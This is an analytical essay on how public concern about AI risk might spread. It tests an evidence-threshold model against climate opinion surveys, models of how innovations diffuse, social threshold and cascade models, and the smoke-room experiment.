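If thresholds are fixed and evidence accumulates, the concerned share can only rise. The longest test of this on a comparable issue is the survey series that tracked the six groups of Americans known as Global Warming's Six Americas. The Alarmed are the group most convinced that warming is a serious and urgent threat. The last column of the table converts their share into the position of the line, in standard deviations from the average threshold for alarm.

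| Survey | Alarmed | Implied position of the line (z) |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2008 | 18% | −0.92 |
| January 2010 | 10% | −1.28 |
| March 2012 | 13% | −1.13 |
| 2014 | 15% | −1.04 |
| September 2021 | 33% | −0.44 |
| December 2022 | 26% | −0.64 |
| Autumn 2024 | 26% | −0.64 |

*Global Warming's Six Americas, January 2010* (George Mason University Center for Climate Change Communication, 2010) reports the early fall. It also shows that the Dismissive, who think global warming is probably a hoax, rose to 16% of the public. *Six Americas, March 2012 and Nov. 2011* (Yale/George Mason University, 2012) reports the partial recovery. The figures for 2021 and 2022 come from the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication, and those for 2014 and 2024 come from *Global Warming's Six Americas, Fall 2024* (Leiserowitz, Maibach and Rosenthal, 2024).

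The Alarmed share grew by 11 percentage points between 2014 and 2024, more than any other group's. Those two surveys alone would make the evidence-threshold model look quite good. But by 2024 the Alarmed had already shrunk from a third of the population to a quarter, and between 2008 and 2010 the line moved back by more than a third of a standard deviation in about 15 months.

Yale/George Mason University's *Six Americas, May 2011* (2011) notes that the high level of concern in 2008 came just before the recession and the theft and release of climate scientists' emails. In the Bayesian account, the recession could have raised people's action odds by giving them more pressing worries, and readers who took the emails as a sign of fraud would have subtracted some evidence. *American opinion cools on global warming* (2010) reports that the share of Americans who thought the planet was warming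 fell by 14 points over the same period, to 57%. The recession can't be the whole explanation, because it had no bearing on whether the planet was warming.

Many people did not hold their views firmly. In Yale/George Mason University's *Six Americas, June 2010* (2010), 65% of the Cautious and 73% of the Disengaged thought their opinions could easily change, and almost half the population wanted some more information before making up their minds. By contrast, 70% of the Dismissive said in May 2011 that they did not need any more information. This supports the idea that people need different amounts of evidence, but if the Dismissive meant it, many of them had no threshold that further evidence could reach.

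The people in the middle also engage with the issue less. *Increasing belief but issue fatigue*, a study of Australian households, notes that engagement in the Six Americas is highest in the groups at either end. In the model, growth is fastest near the middle of the bell curve if everybody sees the same evidence. If people there pay less attention, evidence reaches them more slowly than it reaches people at the edges.

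Australians also became less alarmed for a while. The Alarmed fell from 18% of them in 2011 to 15% in 2016, while the Dismissive grew from 6% to 11%. In the later survey reported in *Comparative analysis of Australian climate change and COVID-19 vaccine audience segments*, 26% were Alarmed and 8% were Dismissive, but people were sorted using four questions instead of the earlier 36, so some of that change may come from the method.

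In the autumn of 2008, 63% of Americans were somewhat or very worried about global warming. The figure fell to 50% by January 2010 and was 66% in April 2026. In the model's terms, the line advanced less than a tenth of a standard deviation in almost 18 years, while the scientific evidence became much stronger.

A defender of the model could answer that E measures publicly visible evidence, and that the public has been seeing less of it. Leiserowitz, Kotcher and colleagues found that the share of Americans who hear about global warming in the media at least once a month fell from a peak of 57% in 2021–22 to 39%. The share who hear people they know talk about it that often fell from 25% to 17%. This answer may be right, but if a danger can grow while becoming less visible, the link Miller needs between AI capability and concern is weaker.

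### When evidence divides people

Total worry about climate change has changed little, but Democrats and Republicans are deeply split. In March 2026 the Pew Research Center asked 3,524 American adults whether the federal government should do more about climate change. According to Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026), 87% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans thought it should, and the gap had been at least 51 points throughout the decade that Pew had asked the question. Another poll that year, described in Global Government Forum's *Climate change concern among US citizens at near-record high* (2026), found worry among Republicans at a new low of 6%. If the same evidence were accumulating for everyone and their thresholds stayed fixed, concern would not fall to a record low in one party while the national figure was near a record high.

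The Bayesian derivation can accommodate this if people disagree about what the evidence means, because they can then all follow Bayes' rule and still update differently. Suppose scientists issue a warning. Someone who trusts them may think the warning four times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't, and so gains two bits of evidence for it. Someone who thinks scientists would issue the warning either way gains none. A third person, who believes only people with a weak case warn so loudly, might think the warning half as likely if the danger is real, and so loses one bit.

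Psychologists disagree about why the split follows party lines. The legal scholar Dan Kahan argues that people interpret evidence in ways that protect their standing in the groups they belong to. Critics reply that people who were all trying to be accurate would split the same way if they trusted different sources. Opinions about climate may be especially prone to either process. *Attitudes to climate change risk*, a study of British opinion, argues that people cannot directly sense such slow, global change, so social and psychological characteristics shape their attitudes instead. By contrast, millions of people use AI, though few of them have directly experienced the dangers that worry Miller.

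A split changes the growth curve, whatever its cause. Suppose there are two equal camps, and in both the line starts one standard deviation below the average threshold. Each round of evidence moves the line forward by 1.5 standard deviations for one camp and back by 0.5 for the other, for an average of half a standard deviation forward. The table compares the two camps with an undivided population whose line moves by that average.

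| Rounds of evidence | Concerned, receptive camp | Concerned, resistant camp | Concerned overall | Concerned if undivided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| 1 | 69% | 7% | 38% | 31% |
| 2 | 98% | 2% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | nearly 100% | 1% | 50% | 69% |
| 4 | nearly 100% | 0.1% | 50% | 84% |

After one round, the divided population is ahead, and a campaigner watching only the total would be encouraged. Two rounds later, its total has stalled at half, and more evidence of the same kind won't raise it, because the total can't exceed the proportion of people whom the evidence makes more worried. American opinion on the causes of warming looks somewhat like this. In Pew's survey, 48% attributed warming mostly to human activity, and NCSE's *The latest Pew Research Center survey on climate change* (2026) quotes Pew's conclusion that this share has largely not changed in a decade.

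The camps can change as younger members replace older ones. In Pew's survey, nearly half of right-leaning adults under 30 said the country was doing too little about climate change, compared with 21% of Republicans over 50. If the young keep their views, the resistant camp will become more receptive over decades, which is too slow to be much help to a movement that expects superhuman AI soon.

The forum post *AI scares and changing public beliefs* argues that concern about AI could split as climate opinion did, but that it does not yet follow existing political divisions. It cites the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the economist Russ Roberts, whose podcast has a more conservative audience, as sceptics who became more worried after Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved alarmingly in public. Two well-known commentators are a poor guide to a population, and many people's views on extinction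 from AI are probably still weak. Weak views are easy to change, but the Cautious and Disengaged of 2010 suggest that they could change in either direction.

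## How does the model differ from the diffusion of innovations?

Miller's bell curve looks like the best-known chart in the diffusion of innovations, the study of how new products and practices spread. But that chart shows when people adopted something, while Miller's shows how much evidence each person needs before becoming concerned about AI risk.

The classic study in the field examined the spread of hybrid corn seed in Iowa. Hybrid corn left the experimental stage in about 1927, and little more than ten years later almost every farmer in the state was planting it. According to Iowa State University's *Changing How We Understand Change*, the sociologist Bryce Ryan drew up a survey in 1942 and assigned his research assistant, Neal Gross, to interview 300 farmers around two small towns. They first published their results in 1943. In *Acceptance and diffusion of hybrid corn seed in two Iowa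 communities*, Ryan and Gross point out that some Iowans used the seed ten years or more before others did, a difference they wanted to explain.

The number of farmers who took up hybrid corn each year followed a bell curve, and the early adopters differed from the late ones in age and social status. Farmers first heard of the seed from salesmen, but it was mainly their neighbours who persuaded them to try it. These findings depend on what farmers could remember years later. According to *How Farm People Accept New Ideas*, Iowa farmers adopted hybrid corn an average of seven years after first hearing of it, so ignorance can explain only part of the delay.

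Living History Farm's *Diffusion of Information* recounts how the sociologist Everett Rogers turned this and similar research into a general theory in his 1962 book on the diffusion of innovations. He sorted adopters into five categories by when they adopt. Innovators (2.5%) adopt more than two standard deviations before the average date, early adopters (13.5%) between two and one standard deviations before it, the early majority (34%) within one standard deviation before it, and the late majority (34%) within one standard deviation after it. Rogers called the remaining 16% laggards.

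These percentages are slightly rounded areas under a bell curve. They would be the same for corn, washing machines or worry about AI, and a campaigner can't use them to predict how long people in any of the categories will take to join.

### Dates and requirements

Suppose the evidence starts at level E₀ and rises at a constant speed v. A person whose concern threshold is θ then becomes concerned after a time of

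t = (θ − E₀) / v.

This formula shifts and stretches the thresholds without changing the shape of their distribution. A bell curve of thresholds therefore produces a bell curve of dates, with a standard deviation of σ/v. If people also don't influence one another, Rogers's innovators are the people in the left tail of Miller's distribution, and the two curves coincide.

The two models' predictions diverge as soon as the evidence speeds up. In the table, the line starts at z = −4, moving at the 0.28 standard deviations a year used in the earlier examples. In the last column, its speed doubles every three years.

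| Line reaches | Category then complete | Years taken at constant speed | Years taken if speed doubles every three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| z = −2 | Innovators | 7.1 | 4.2 |
| z = −1 | Early adopters | 10.7 | 5.4 |
| z = 0 | Early majority | 14.3 | 6.3 |
| z = 1 | Late majority | 17.9 | 7.1 |

The early majority takes more than three and a half years to become concerned when evidence accumulates at a constant speed, but 11 months when it accelerates. Thresholds are spread exactly as widely in both populations, though an observer of the second might conclude that its people were unusually alike.

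Sudden news has a similar effect. If one alarming week moved the line from z = −3 to z = −2, about 21,400 people in a million would become concerned that week, even though some needed a full standard deviation more evidence than others. If the evidence then did not change for five years, two people with almost identical thresholds could join five years apart.

Household appliances have spread at very different speeds. Hall (2004) reports in *Innovation and Diffusion* that washing machines took over 40 years to spread from a quarter of homes in the United States to three quarters, while video recorders took less than ten. If people's requirements for adopting each product followed a bell curve, both products crossed the same 1.35 standard deviations, but the video recorder did so at least four times as fast. Rogers's categories don't show this difference because they are defined by each innovation's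 own standard deviation.

The adopter categories also can't be assigned until adoption is nearly over. Nobody can calculate the average date on which Britons became concerned about AI until most of those who will ever become concerned have done so. The people at PauseAI's marches today might be the first 2.5% of a future majority, or they might already be most of the people who will ever march.

Concern can also fade, whereas a chart of cumulative adoption only rises. Hall explains that people rarely abandon a new technology because they pay most of the cost upfront and can't recover it. A factory that has bought a machine and trained its workers has little reason to go back to its old machine. She makes an exception for fads and for some business and medical practices, where much of what adopters put in is time and effort. Worry about AI is closer to these. Somebody who stops worrying has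 no equipment to write off, and the Alarmed group in the American climate surveys has shrunk, which shows how readily people can stop.

Calling someone a "laggard" also implies that the innovation is better than what it replaces. David (2003), in *Zvi Griliches on Diffusion, Lags and Productivity Growth*, observes that both the rural sociologists and the early economists assumed innovations were better from the day they appeared. For hybrid corn, the harvest eventually supported that assumption. But people disagree about whether the danger from AI is real, and someone who never becomes concerned may turn out to have been right.

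### Copying and outside news

Ryan's farmers learned of the seed from salesmen and took it up because of neighbours, and a model that the marketing scholar Frank Bass published in 1969 gives each of these channels its own term. If p is the share of people who have adopted, the share grows at the rate

dp/dt = (γ + λp)(1 − p).

The factor 1 − p is the share of people who have not yet adopted. The external term, γ, is the rate at which advertising, news and other outside sources lead them to adopt, and it stays constant as adoption spreads. The imitative term, λp, grows with the number of adopters whom a person might meet and copy.

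Young illustrates the model with γ = 0.0025 and λ = 0.75. At first, all the growth comes from outside, and 0.25% of the population adopts per period. By the time 1% have adopted, imitation accounts for three quarters of new adoptions, and by the time 10% have, it accounts for 97%. Hall reports that when researchers fitted the model to sales of consumer durables, word of mouth also mattered much more than the media.

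γ differs from Miller's rising evidence, though both come from outside. On its own, γ can't produce an S-curve. If outside sources win over a fixed proportion of the remaining people each month, the largest number adopt in the first month, because that is when the most people remain. Young shows that this is still true when some people respond much faster than others, because the fast responders adopt first and leave a smaller, slower group behind.

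The Bass model needs imitation to produce an S-curve, while the evidence-threshold model produces one from the spread of thresholds. Imitation is also a simple explanation for the growth Miller reported. If outside recruitment is negligible and each member brings in new members at a rate of about 1.2 a year, membership doubles every seven months while the group is small. A bell curve of thresholds produces the same growth only if the evidence accelerates steadily.

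### The farm on which a reaper paid

The evidence-threshold model has a closer relative in economics, which grew out of an argument about corn in Iowa. In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches fitted S-curves to the spread of hybrid corn seed in different states. He attributed the speed of each spread to how profitable the seed was, and its starting date to how soon seed companies had bred a variety for the local soil and climate. He didn't explain why farmers in the same state adopted the seed at different times. In 1961 another economist, Edwin Mansfield, explained such differences for industrial machinery by proposing that news of it spread by word of mouth, like an infection.

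David was not convinced, because farms differed in ways that news could not change. Hybrid corn needed fertiliser, more water and better weed control, and farmers needed enough cash to buy new seed after a bad harvest. A farmer could know all about the seed and still be right to refuse it. David calls such people "rational non-adopters", and they would be one explanation for the seven years between hearing about the seed and planting it.

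He worked this idea out for the mechanical reaper, a horse-drawn machine that cut grain. A reaper cost about the same whatever the size of the farm, but it saved wages on every acre. The acreage at which it paid was therefore

threshold acreage = yearly cost of the reaper / wages saved per acre.

For example, a reaper that costs $30 a year and saves 75 cents an acre pays on farms with more than 40 acres of grain. If wages rise until it saves a dollar an acre, the threshold falls to 30 acres, and farms with between 30 and 40 acres now have a reason to buy one.

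American inventors patented reapers in 1833 and 1834, but farmers did not buy many until the mid-1850s. *Reaping the Benefits of the Reaper* (Rhodes, 2016) summarises David's explanation. Farms were growing as grain production moved to the Midwest, and railway building had made labour more expensive relative to machines. By David's estimate, a reaper paid for itself in 1849–53 only on farms with at least 21 acres more grain than average. Over the next four years, the gap shrank to about 5 acres. David assumed that farm sizes followed a bell curve around the average. If its standard deviation was, say, 15 acres, the share of farms large enough for a reaper rose from 8% to 37%.

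This model has the same structure as Miller's, with farms in place of people and a falling threshold acreage in place of a rising level of evidence. Economists call it a probit model, after a statistical method that uses the same function Φ. In *Models of technology diffusion*, Geroski (2000) compares it with the epidemic model, which he found to be the most common explanation of S-curves. People in an epidemic model adopt a technology once they learn about it, whereas non-adopters in a probit model already know about the technology but it doesn't yet suit them.

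David describes the second situation as a moving equilibrium. Each farmer makes the right choice at every moment, and the choices change because wages, prices and machines change. The difference between the two situations mattered to governments that paid for demonstration programmes, since showing a reaper to a farmer with ten acres would not make it profitable. David developed a general version of the argument in a 1969 paper, which Cabral's *Equilibrium, epidemic and catastrophe* lists among the famous works that went unpublished for a long time.

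Hall says this model gives an S-curve if the technology's benefits vary across buyers in roughly a bell shape and its cost is constant or falling. The second condition is too loose, because if both cost and benefits stayed constant, everybody who would ever buy would do so on the first day. Either the cost must keep falling or the benefits must keep rising, just as the evidence must keep rising in Miller's model.

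The reaper model has met serious objections. The economist Alan Olmstead argued in the 1970s that farmers often shared a reaper, so the total acreage it would cut mattered more than the size of the buyer's own farm. He also criticised David for assuming that the reaper hardly improved between 1833 and the 1870s, although the first models were crude and unreliable. David's 2003 account does mention an important improvement that Cyrus McCormick, the best-known manufacturer, patented in 1845. An older explanation of the boom is that the Crimean War restricted Russian grain exports and raised the price of wheat.

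Both objections have counterparts in the case of AI. Households may form a view of the danger together, as farmers bought reapers together. Concern may also grow slowly at first because the evidence is still poor, rather than because persuasion is slow. The early reapers were poor too. McCormick sold two in 1840 and later admitted that they were not very useful.

Despite these difficulties, economic historians can find grain acreages, wages and machine prices in old records without knowing how many farmers bought reapers. If they also know how many farms there were of each size, they can predict how many reapers were sold and check the prediction against actual sales, which may prove it wrong. Nobody has yet found an equivalent of acreage for people's concern thresholds.

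### What each process does to the curve

Young compares three processes by which an innovation can spread. In contagion, people adopt it after contact with someone who already has. In social influence, they adopt it when enough others have, regardless of how well it has worked. In social learning, they adopt it once earlier adopters' experience convinces them that it is worthwhile. An S-curve alone can't show which process produced it, but Young found that finer details of the curve can rule some out, even if people differ in ways nobody has measured.

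Young's test for contagion divides the rate of new adoption by p(1 − p), which measures how often adopters and non-adopters would meet if everybody mixed at random. In the Bass model this ratio is λ + γ/p, which falls as p rises. Young proves that the ratio always falls under contagion with some outside influence, whatever mix of quick and slow responders the population contains, because the people who catch on most easily adopt first. The yearly number of new adopters therefore can't still be rising once half the population has adopted. Under social influence or social learning, the ratio can rise, and adoption can keep accelerating well after half the population has adopted.

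The same ratio for the evidence-threshold model, with normal thresholds and steadily rising evidence, is v × φ(z) / [Φ(z)(1 − Φ(z))]. The table gives each model's ratio as a multiple of its value when half the population has adopted, using Young's example values for the Bass model.

| Share adopted or concerned | Bass model | Normal thresholds, steady evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.45 | 2.06 |
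| 2.3% | 1.14 | 1.52 |
| 16% | 1.01 | 1.14 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 84% | just under 1 | 1.14 |
| 98% | just under 1 | 1.52 |

Both columns fall until the halfway point. After that, the Bass ratio keeps falling very slightly, while the ratio for normal thresholds rises again. So this test could separate contagion from Miller's model only after half the population had become concerned, which is far too late to help a small movement. If thresholds follow the logistic curve, the test never works, because steady evidence then gives a constant ratio and the same growth curve as pure imitation.

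In a young movement p is tiny, so the ratio is nearly equal to the percentage growth rate. A falling growth rate would fit either contagion or steady evidence. A rising one would count against contagion, but not against social influence or accelerating evidence. Young gives an example of social influence in which adoption grows faster than exponentially until 10% have adopted. In another example, adoption stops permanently at 50% because nobody else has a low enough social threshold (the share of others who must act before a person does).

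Social learning fits concern about AI risk less well than it fitted corn. An Iowa farmer could see whether a neighbour's crop was better than his own. Rogers thought innovations spread more easily when people could try them and see the results, which Hall lists as trialability and observability. Worry about extinction has little of either. A worried neighbour can pass on arguments or make worrying seem less odd, but has no results to show. People can learn from smaller AI accidents, which are public evidence and would move Miller's line for everyone.

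Young recommends his method for cases where good records of individuals are missing, and says it does not replace them. Maps of how an innovation typically spreads don't distinguish social influence from differences between adopters either, since Kandler and Steele (2009) show in *Innovation diffusion in time and space* that the pattern is consistent with both. National totals can also mislead. David notes that if Griliches had combined the data for all the corn states, he would have seen one long, gentle curve instead of several steep ones that began in different years. A slow national rise in concern could likewise consist of sudden rises in one city or profession after another.

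Ryan's questionnaire is a better guide to what data researchers should collect. They could ask people when they first heard that AI might be dangerous, who told them, when they became worried and how many of their friends were already worried. A long gap between hearing and worrying would be evidence against simple contagion. If people with similar prior opinions became concerned at different times depending on their friends, thresholds for public evidence could not fully explain the timing.

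### Were the first people to worry a different kind of person?

Rogers's categories also describe character, with innovators keen to experiment and laggards attached to tradition. In the evidence-threshold model, the first people to worry about AI need to differ from everyone else only in their threshold, the amount of evidence it takes to make them worry. People who joined the field of AI safety early have given some informal testimony about whether that was the only difference.

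In an online discussion, the AI researcher Richard Ngo divided the field into four waves. The founders set up its first institutions and ideas before about 2015. Ngo lists eleven of them, including the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The "old guard" joined or supported the founders in the same period. The "safety scalers", among whom Ngo counts himself, arrived between about 2015 and about 2020, as the field became professional and began to recruit. The newcomers have joined since.

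Ngo says his most insightful conversations are still with people who were there at the beginning, and he doubts that the later waves contain many people who could have founded the field. If he is right, people who are willing to worry early also tend to be unusually able. But he also suggests that the early years of blogging may have brought people together in a way that can't be repeated, or that founders may seem brilliant because they know their own framework best. He warns that his grouping relies on vague impressions and gossip, and admits that he needed a lot of social proof himself before he joined.

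The comparison also has a selection problem. The founders Ngo can still talk to are those who stayed for more than a decade, while the newcomers include people who will leave within a year or two. That would make the first wave look better even if both groups had been equally able when they arrived.

Another participant replied that the people who joined before ChatGPT showed a suspicious amount of social contagion. About a dozen people who attended the participant's college between 2017 and 2020 now work full-time in AI safety, far more than from other colleges at the same university. Students at all the colleges could read the same books and websites, so the cluster suggests that friends recruited friends. But this is only one college, which the participant noticed because they went there, and it may have attracted similar people to begin with. The participant also thought that contagion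 might have mattered less for those who joined between 2012 and 2016.

A third person in the discussion had worried about an AI takeover since 1994, after reading a Vernor Vinge novel in the first year of college. They went into cryptography because they expected plenty of smarter people to work on the problem. Yudkowsky read Vinge as a teenager, but at first he wanted superhuman AI to arrive as soon as possible. He turned to safety only around 2000.

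## What changes when people also watch one another?

When it starts to rain, people in the street put up their umbrellas at about the same time because they all want to stay dry. The sociologist Max Weber used this example to distinguish people who react to the same event from people who react to one another. In the evidence-threshold model, people react to evidence about AI the way Weber's pedestrians react to rain. Another sociologist, Mark Granovetter, thought that even in a shower some people look at other umbrellas before opening their own. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978), he worked out what happens in a crowd where everyone watches the others.

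Each person in Granovetter's model has a social threshold, the number or share of others who must act before that person will. His main example was a riot, which becomes safer to join as it grows because the police are less likely to catch any one rioter. People who have little to lose join early, while respectable citizens wait until almost everyone else has joined, or stay out.

### One person's threshold

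Granovetter imagines 100 people in a square, one with each social threshold from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 sees one rioter and joins in. There are now two rioters, so the person with threshold 2 joins, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

If someone whose threshold is 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the first rioter still breaks a window, but everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters, so the riot ends with one. The average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51. Newspapers would probably describe the original crowd as radicals and the second as decent citizens watching a lone troublemaker. Granovetter warns against inferring what people want from what a crowd did. By the same reasoning, a poorly attended march about AI could come from a public almost as willing to march as the public behind a large one.

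Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, state the general rule that a riot reaches everyone only if, for every number L from 0 to 99, more than L people have thresholds of L or less. They give the example of a group in which everybody would act as soon as one other person did. These people are on average much more willing to act than Granovetter's crowd, but nobody acts because nobody will go first.

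Chance can also stop a riot from spreading. Suppose that 1% of a city's population has each threshold from 0 to 99, and that 100 residents gather at random. Granovetter calculates that 37% of such crowds contain nobody with threshold 0. Another 14% contain one such person but nobody with threshold 1. Just over half the crowds therefore end with one rioter or none, although the city as a whole has the same mix of thresholds that produced a full riot before.

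Granovetter also tried a bell curve of social thresholds with a mean of 25. When the standard deviation is small, hardly anybody will start a riot. As it increases, the final number of rioters rises gradually to about six, then jumps to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of about 12.2. Solving his equation gives a riot of about four people at a standard deviation of 12 and one that practically everyone joins at 12.3.

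At the jump, only about two people in the crowd would riot alone. They draw in a few others, but few people have thresholds just above that number. A slightly wider bell curve puts just enough people in that range for the riot to reach the middle of the curve, where thresholds are densest. Granovetter admits that he has no sociological explanation for the jump beyond this arithmetic. If the curve becomes much wider, the riot shrinks again because more people have thresholds too high for any crowd to meet.

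The economist Thomas Schelling popularised a similar idea, critical mass, in a 1978 book. *Notes for a history of the critical mass model* lists applause, jaywalking and attendance at faculty seminars among his examples. If lecturers will come to a seminar only when enough colleagues do, either high attendance or no attendance can persist. Each is an equilibrium, a level of participation at which nobody else wants to join or leave. Schelling looked for all the equilibria a group could have, whereas Granovetter started with nobody taking part and followed the group to the first equilibrium it reached.

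### Evidence and influence in one equation

The evidence-threshold model becomes a model of both rain and umbrellas if other people's concern is added to the evidence:

x = Φ((E + βx − μ) / σ).

Here x is the share of people who are concerned, and the influence β is how far the line would move if everyone else became concerned. When β is zero, people react only to public evidence. A friend's worry may count as evidence or make worrying less embarrassing, and the equation is the same in either case.

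Someone with concern threshold θ now becomes concerned when x reaches (θ − E) / β. That value is their social threshold, and it falls as the evidence rises. In Granovetter's riot, the evidence stays fixed, and about four people riot when the social thresholds have a standard deviation of 12. If news of an outrage lowered every threshold in that crowd by half a person, the number of rioters would rise to nearly 100.

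Whether such jumps are possible depends on β. Suppose that σ is 1 and the line is at the mean, where the bell curve is densest. Moving the line by a hundredth of a standard deviation passes about 0.4% of the population there. If another 1% of people become concerned, the line moves by β hundredths and passes about 0.4 × β% more. At a β of about 2.5, each new 1% therefore brings in another 1%. The exact condition for two stable outcomes to be possible at the same level of evidence is

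β > σ√(2π), or about 2.51σ.

Weaker influence makes the concerned share rise faster as evidence grows, but without a sudden jump. Raising the share from 10% to 90% takes 2.56 standard deviations of evidence with no influence, and 0.96 with β = 2σ.

The table shows a case with stronger influence, σ = 1 and β = 4. Evidence is measured from the average concern threshold.

| Evidence (E − μ) | Concerned without influence | Concerned if evidence has been rising | Concerned if evidence has been falling |
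|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.13% | 0.14% | 0.14% |
| −2.5 | 0.6% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| −2.2 | 1.4% | 1.6% | 94% |
| −2 | 2.3% | 3% | 97% |
| −1.8 | 3.6% | 6% | 98% |
| −1.64 | 5% | 14% | 99% |
| −1.6 | 5.5% | 99% | 99% |

As the evidence strengthens, the concerned share rises slowly to about 17%. When the evidence passes −1.63, this low equilibrium disappears and the share jumps to about 99%. Without influence, only 5% would be concerned at that point. If the evidence then weakens, most people stay concerned because the people around them are. The share is still 83% when the evidence falls to −2.37, and then it drops suddenly to about 1%.

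Between those two levels, the same evidence can lead to either outcome, depending on the population's history. At −2, for example, concern is stable at both 3% and 97%, and the equilibrium at exactly half is unstable. If some event briefly persuaded more than half the population to worry, concern would keep spreading to 97% with no further evidence.

A growing movement would get little early warning of such a jump. When 32 people in a million are concerned, their influence moves the line by only about a ten-thousandth of a standard deviation, even with β = 4. Suppose the evidence rises at 0.28 standard deviations a year, as in the earlier examples. The number of concerned people at first doubles every seven months. The doubling time lengthens to about ten months by the time roughly 1.5% are concerned, much as it would without influence. It then shortens to about seven months when 7% are concerned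 and just over four when 11% are. Until then, there is no hint of a coming jump in the growth rate, and accelerating evidence could produce the same pattern.

Nobody has measured β for concern about AI, so a jump to 99% is only an illustration. The equation also assumes that people are either concerned or unconcerned. The economists William Brock and Steven Durlauf developed a formal version of the critical mass model and found that multiple equilibria require stricter conditions when people have more options, according to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*. If people can worry about jobs, extinction, chatbots or nothing, they might therefore need to influence each other more strongly before their concern could jump.

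### What people keep to themselves

A population can look calm while many of its members privately want change. Granovetter takes an example from the sociologist David Matza, who interviewed delinquent boys. Most of them did not think stealing was right or particularly want to do it, but each went along because a boy who held back would have lost status.

The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification, which means publicly supporting something other than what one would choose in a secret ballot. He used it to explain why revolutions take people by surprise. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) recounts that the CIA studied Iran in September 1977 and judged the Shah's position very secure. The Shah fell 16 months later. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive.

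In Kuran's model, people choose which side to support publicly by weighing reputation against integrity. Supporting a side brings more rewards when more people support it. People feel psychological discomfort when they support the side they privately dislike, and those with stronger views feel more of it. As long as the opposition looks tiny, even people who detest the government may find it better to stay quiet.

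One of Kuran's examples has stable equilibria at no public support for the opposition and at unanimous support, with a tipping point at 20%. If people came to expect that slightly more than 20% would support the opposition, everybody would end up supporting it. He then lets private opinion turn further against the government, until a fifth of the population wholly agrees with the opposition. The tipping point falls to 15%, but nobody changes sides. He concludes that a shift in private opinion can prepare a revolution but can't start one. Something also has to change what people expect of each other, or how much each side can reward its supporters.

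In the combined equation, by contrast, rising evidence eventually causes a jump by itself. The two models differ in the left tail. Kuran's private preferences have an upper limit, and in this example even the people at that limit stay silent if they expect to be alone. A bell curve has no such limit, so as the evidence rises somebody is always ready to go first. Some people have already gone first over AI, since two came to PauseAI's first protest. Protesters in Britain risk embarrassment, which is much less than Iranians risked from the Shah's secret police. Kuran's argument applies better to people inside AI companies or governments, who may risk their careers by speaking out.

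East Germany is a well-documented case of private discontent becoming public. In 1953 the regime crushed a revolt of half a million people. Lohmann (1997) writes in *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?* that mass demonstrations were then unheard of until the autumn of 1989. On 4 September, around 1,200 people gathered at St Nicholas Church in Leipzig, according to Deutschlandmuseum's *The SED hates Mondays!*. By early October there were 10,000 protesters, and the authorities used violence against them. The City of Leipzig's *The Peaceful Revolution* reports a crowd of 70,000 on Monday 9 October. Lohmann reports that the crowds peaked at more than 300,000 on 6 November, and the Berlin Wall fell a few days later.

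Between early September and the peak, turnout at the Monday demonstrations in Leipzig doubled about every eight days. East Germans had had forty years to form an opinion of their government, so this growth is hard to explain as each person separately learning something new about it. *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* (Lohmann, 1994) interprets 42 of these demonstrations as an informational cascade, in which the protests publicly revealed things about the regime that had been hidden. People at home could judge from the size of a crowd how many others were unhappy enough to risk protesting.

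People learn from the size of a march only if it surprises them. If everybody expects the usual 300 people, they learn nothing when 300 come, but they might learn something if 3,000 do. Who comes matters too. Committed activists would have come anyway, so a turnout of ordinary citizens is better evidence of the general mood. But the Leipzig crowds also affected how dangerous it was to protest. Armed security forces faced the 70,000 protesters on 9 October and did not stop them, so people who joined the next week had good reason to feel safer, whatever they had learned about public opinion.

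Lohmann shows with a small example that influence can produce several outcomes even among people who care only about results. Ten people can overthrow a regime if at least three of them revolt. Each person knows their own cost of taking part, which is equally likely to be anything from zero to the full benefit of success. Each joins if the chance of being the decisive third rebel is worth that cost. The same group can end up in any of three equilibria, depending only on what people expect of one another. Each person takes part with a probability of 0, about 4% or about 28%, and the corresponding chances of overthrowing the regime are zero, about half a percent and about 57%.

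This reasoning works for ten people because each has a real chance of being decisive. Lohmann acknowledges that it is much harder to explain the participation of hundreds of thousands this way. She also distrusts surveys that ask protesters about their motives afterwards. In late 1990, when everybody knew the revolution had succeeded, researchers questioned 1,300 Leipzig citizens about the protests, and many said they had believed their own participation would make a difference. She doubts they would have given the same answers if the revolution had failed.

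### Smoke and fire alarms

Other people's calm can influence us as much as their alarm. In 1968, the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. In an essay that Grace (2021) quotes at length, Eliezer Yudkowsky reports that students responded 75% of the time when they were alone, but only 10% of the time when they sat with two actors who pretended not to care. He also reports that five of eight groups of three ordinary students did not react, even when the smoke made them cough.

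If the students in those groups had behaved as they did alone, at least one of the three would have responded in about 98% of groups. Instead, somebody responded in three of the eight groups. Eight groups is a small sample, but the gap is too wide to attribute to chance. It has at least two possible explanations. The students may have been afraid of looking frightened, or they may have taken one another's calm as evidence that the smoke was harmless. Darley and Latané preferred the second explanation.

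Yudkowsky argues that people treat advanced AI as the groups treated the smoke. In his view, a fire alarm mainly gives everybody permission to leave. People can already see the smoke, but when an alarm rings, they also know that everybody else has heard it, so nobody will look foolish for walking out. He thinks no such alarm exists for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities. He expects that no single development will make worry respectable for everyone at once, and that things will look much the same until AGI arrives. He concludes that people who are waiting for permission to worry will wait too long, and that they should act now.

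Katja Grace agrees with much of the essay but doubts that fire alarms work as Yudkowsky describes. She cites a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment in which an alarm was also ringing. The person who was alone got up to investigate, but the people surrounded by actors stayed in their seats. In another film, people who hear an alarm wait for someone to tell them what to do. If people often ignore alarms, nobody who hears one can be sure that everyone else thinks it is time to leave. A few films are weak evidence of how often people ignore alarms, but they show that an alarm doesn't always overcome this kind of paralysis.

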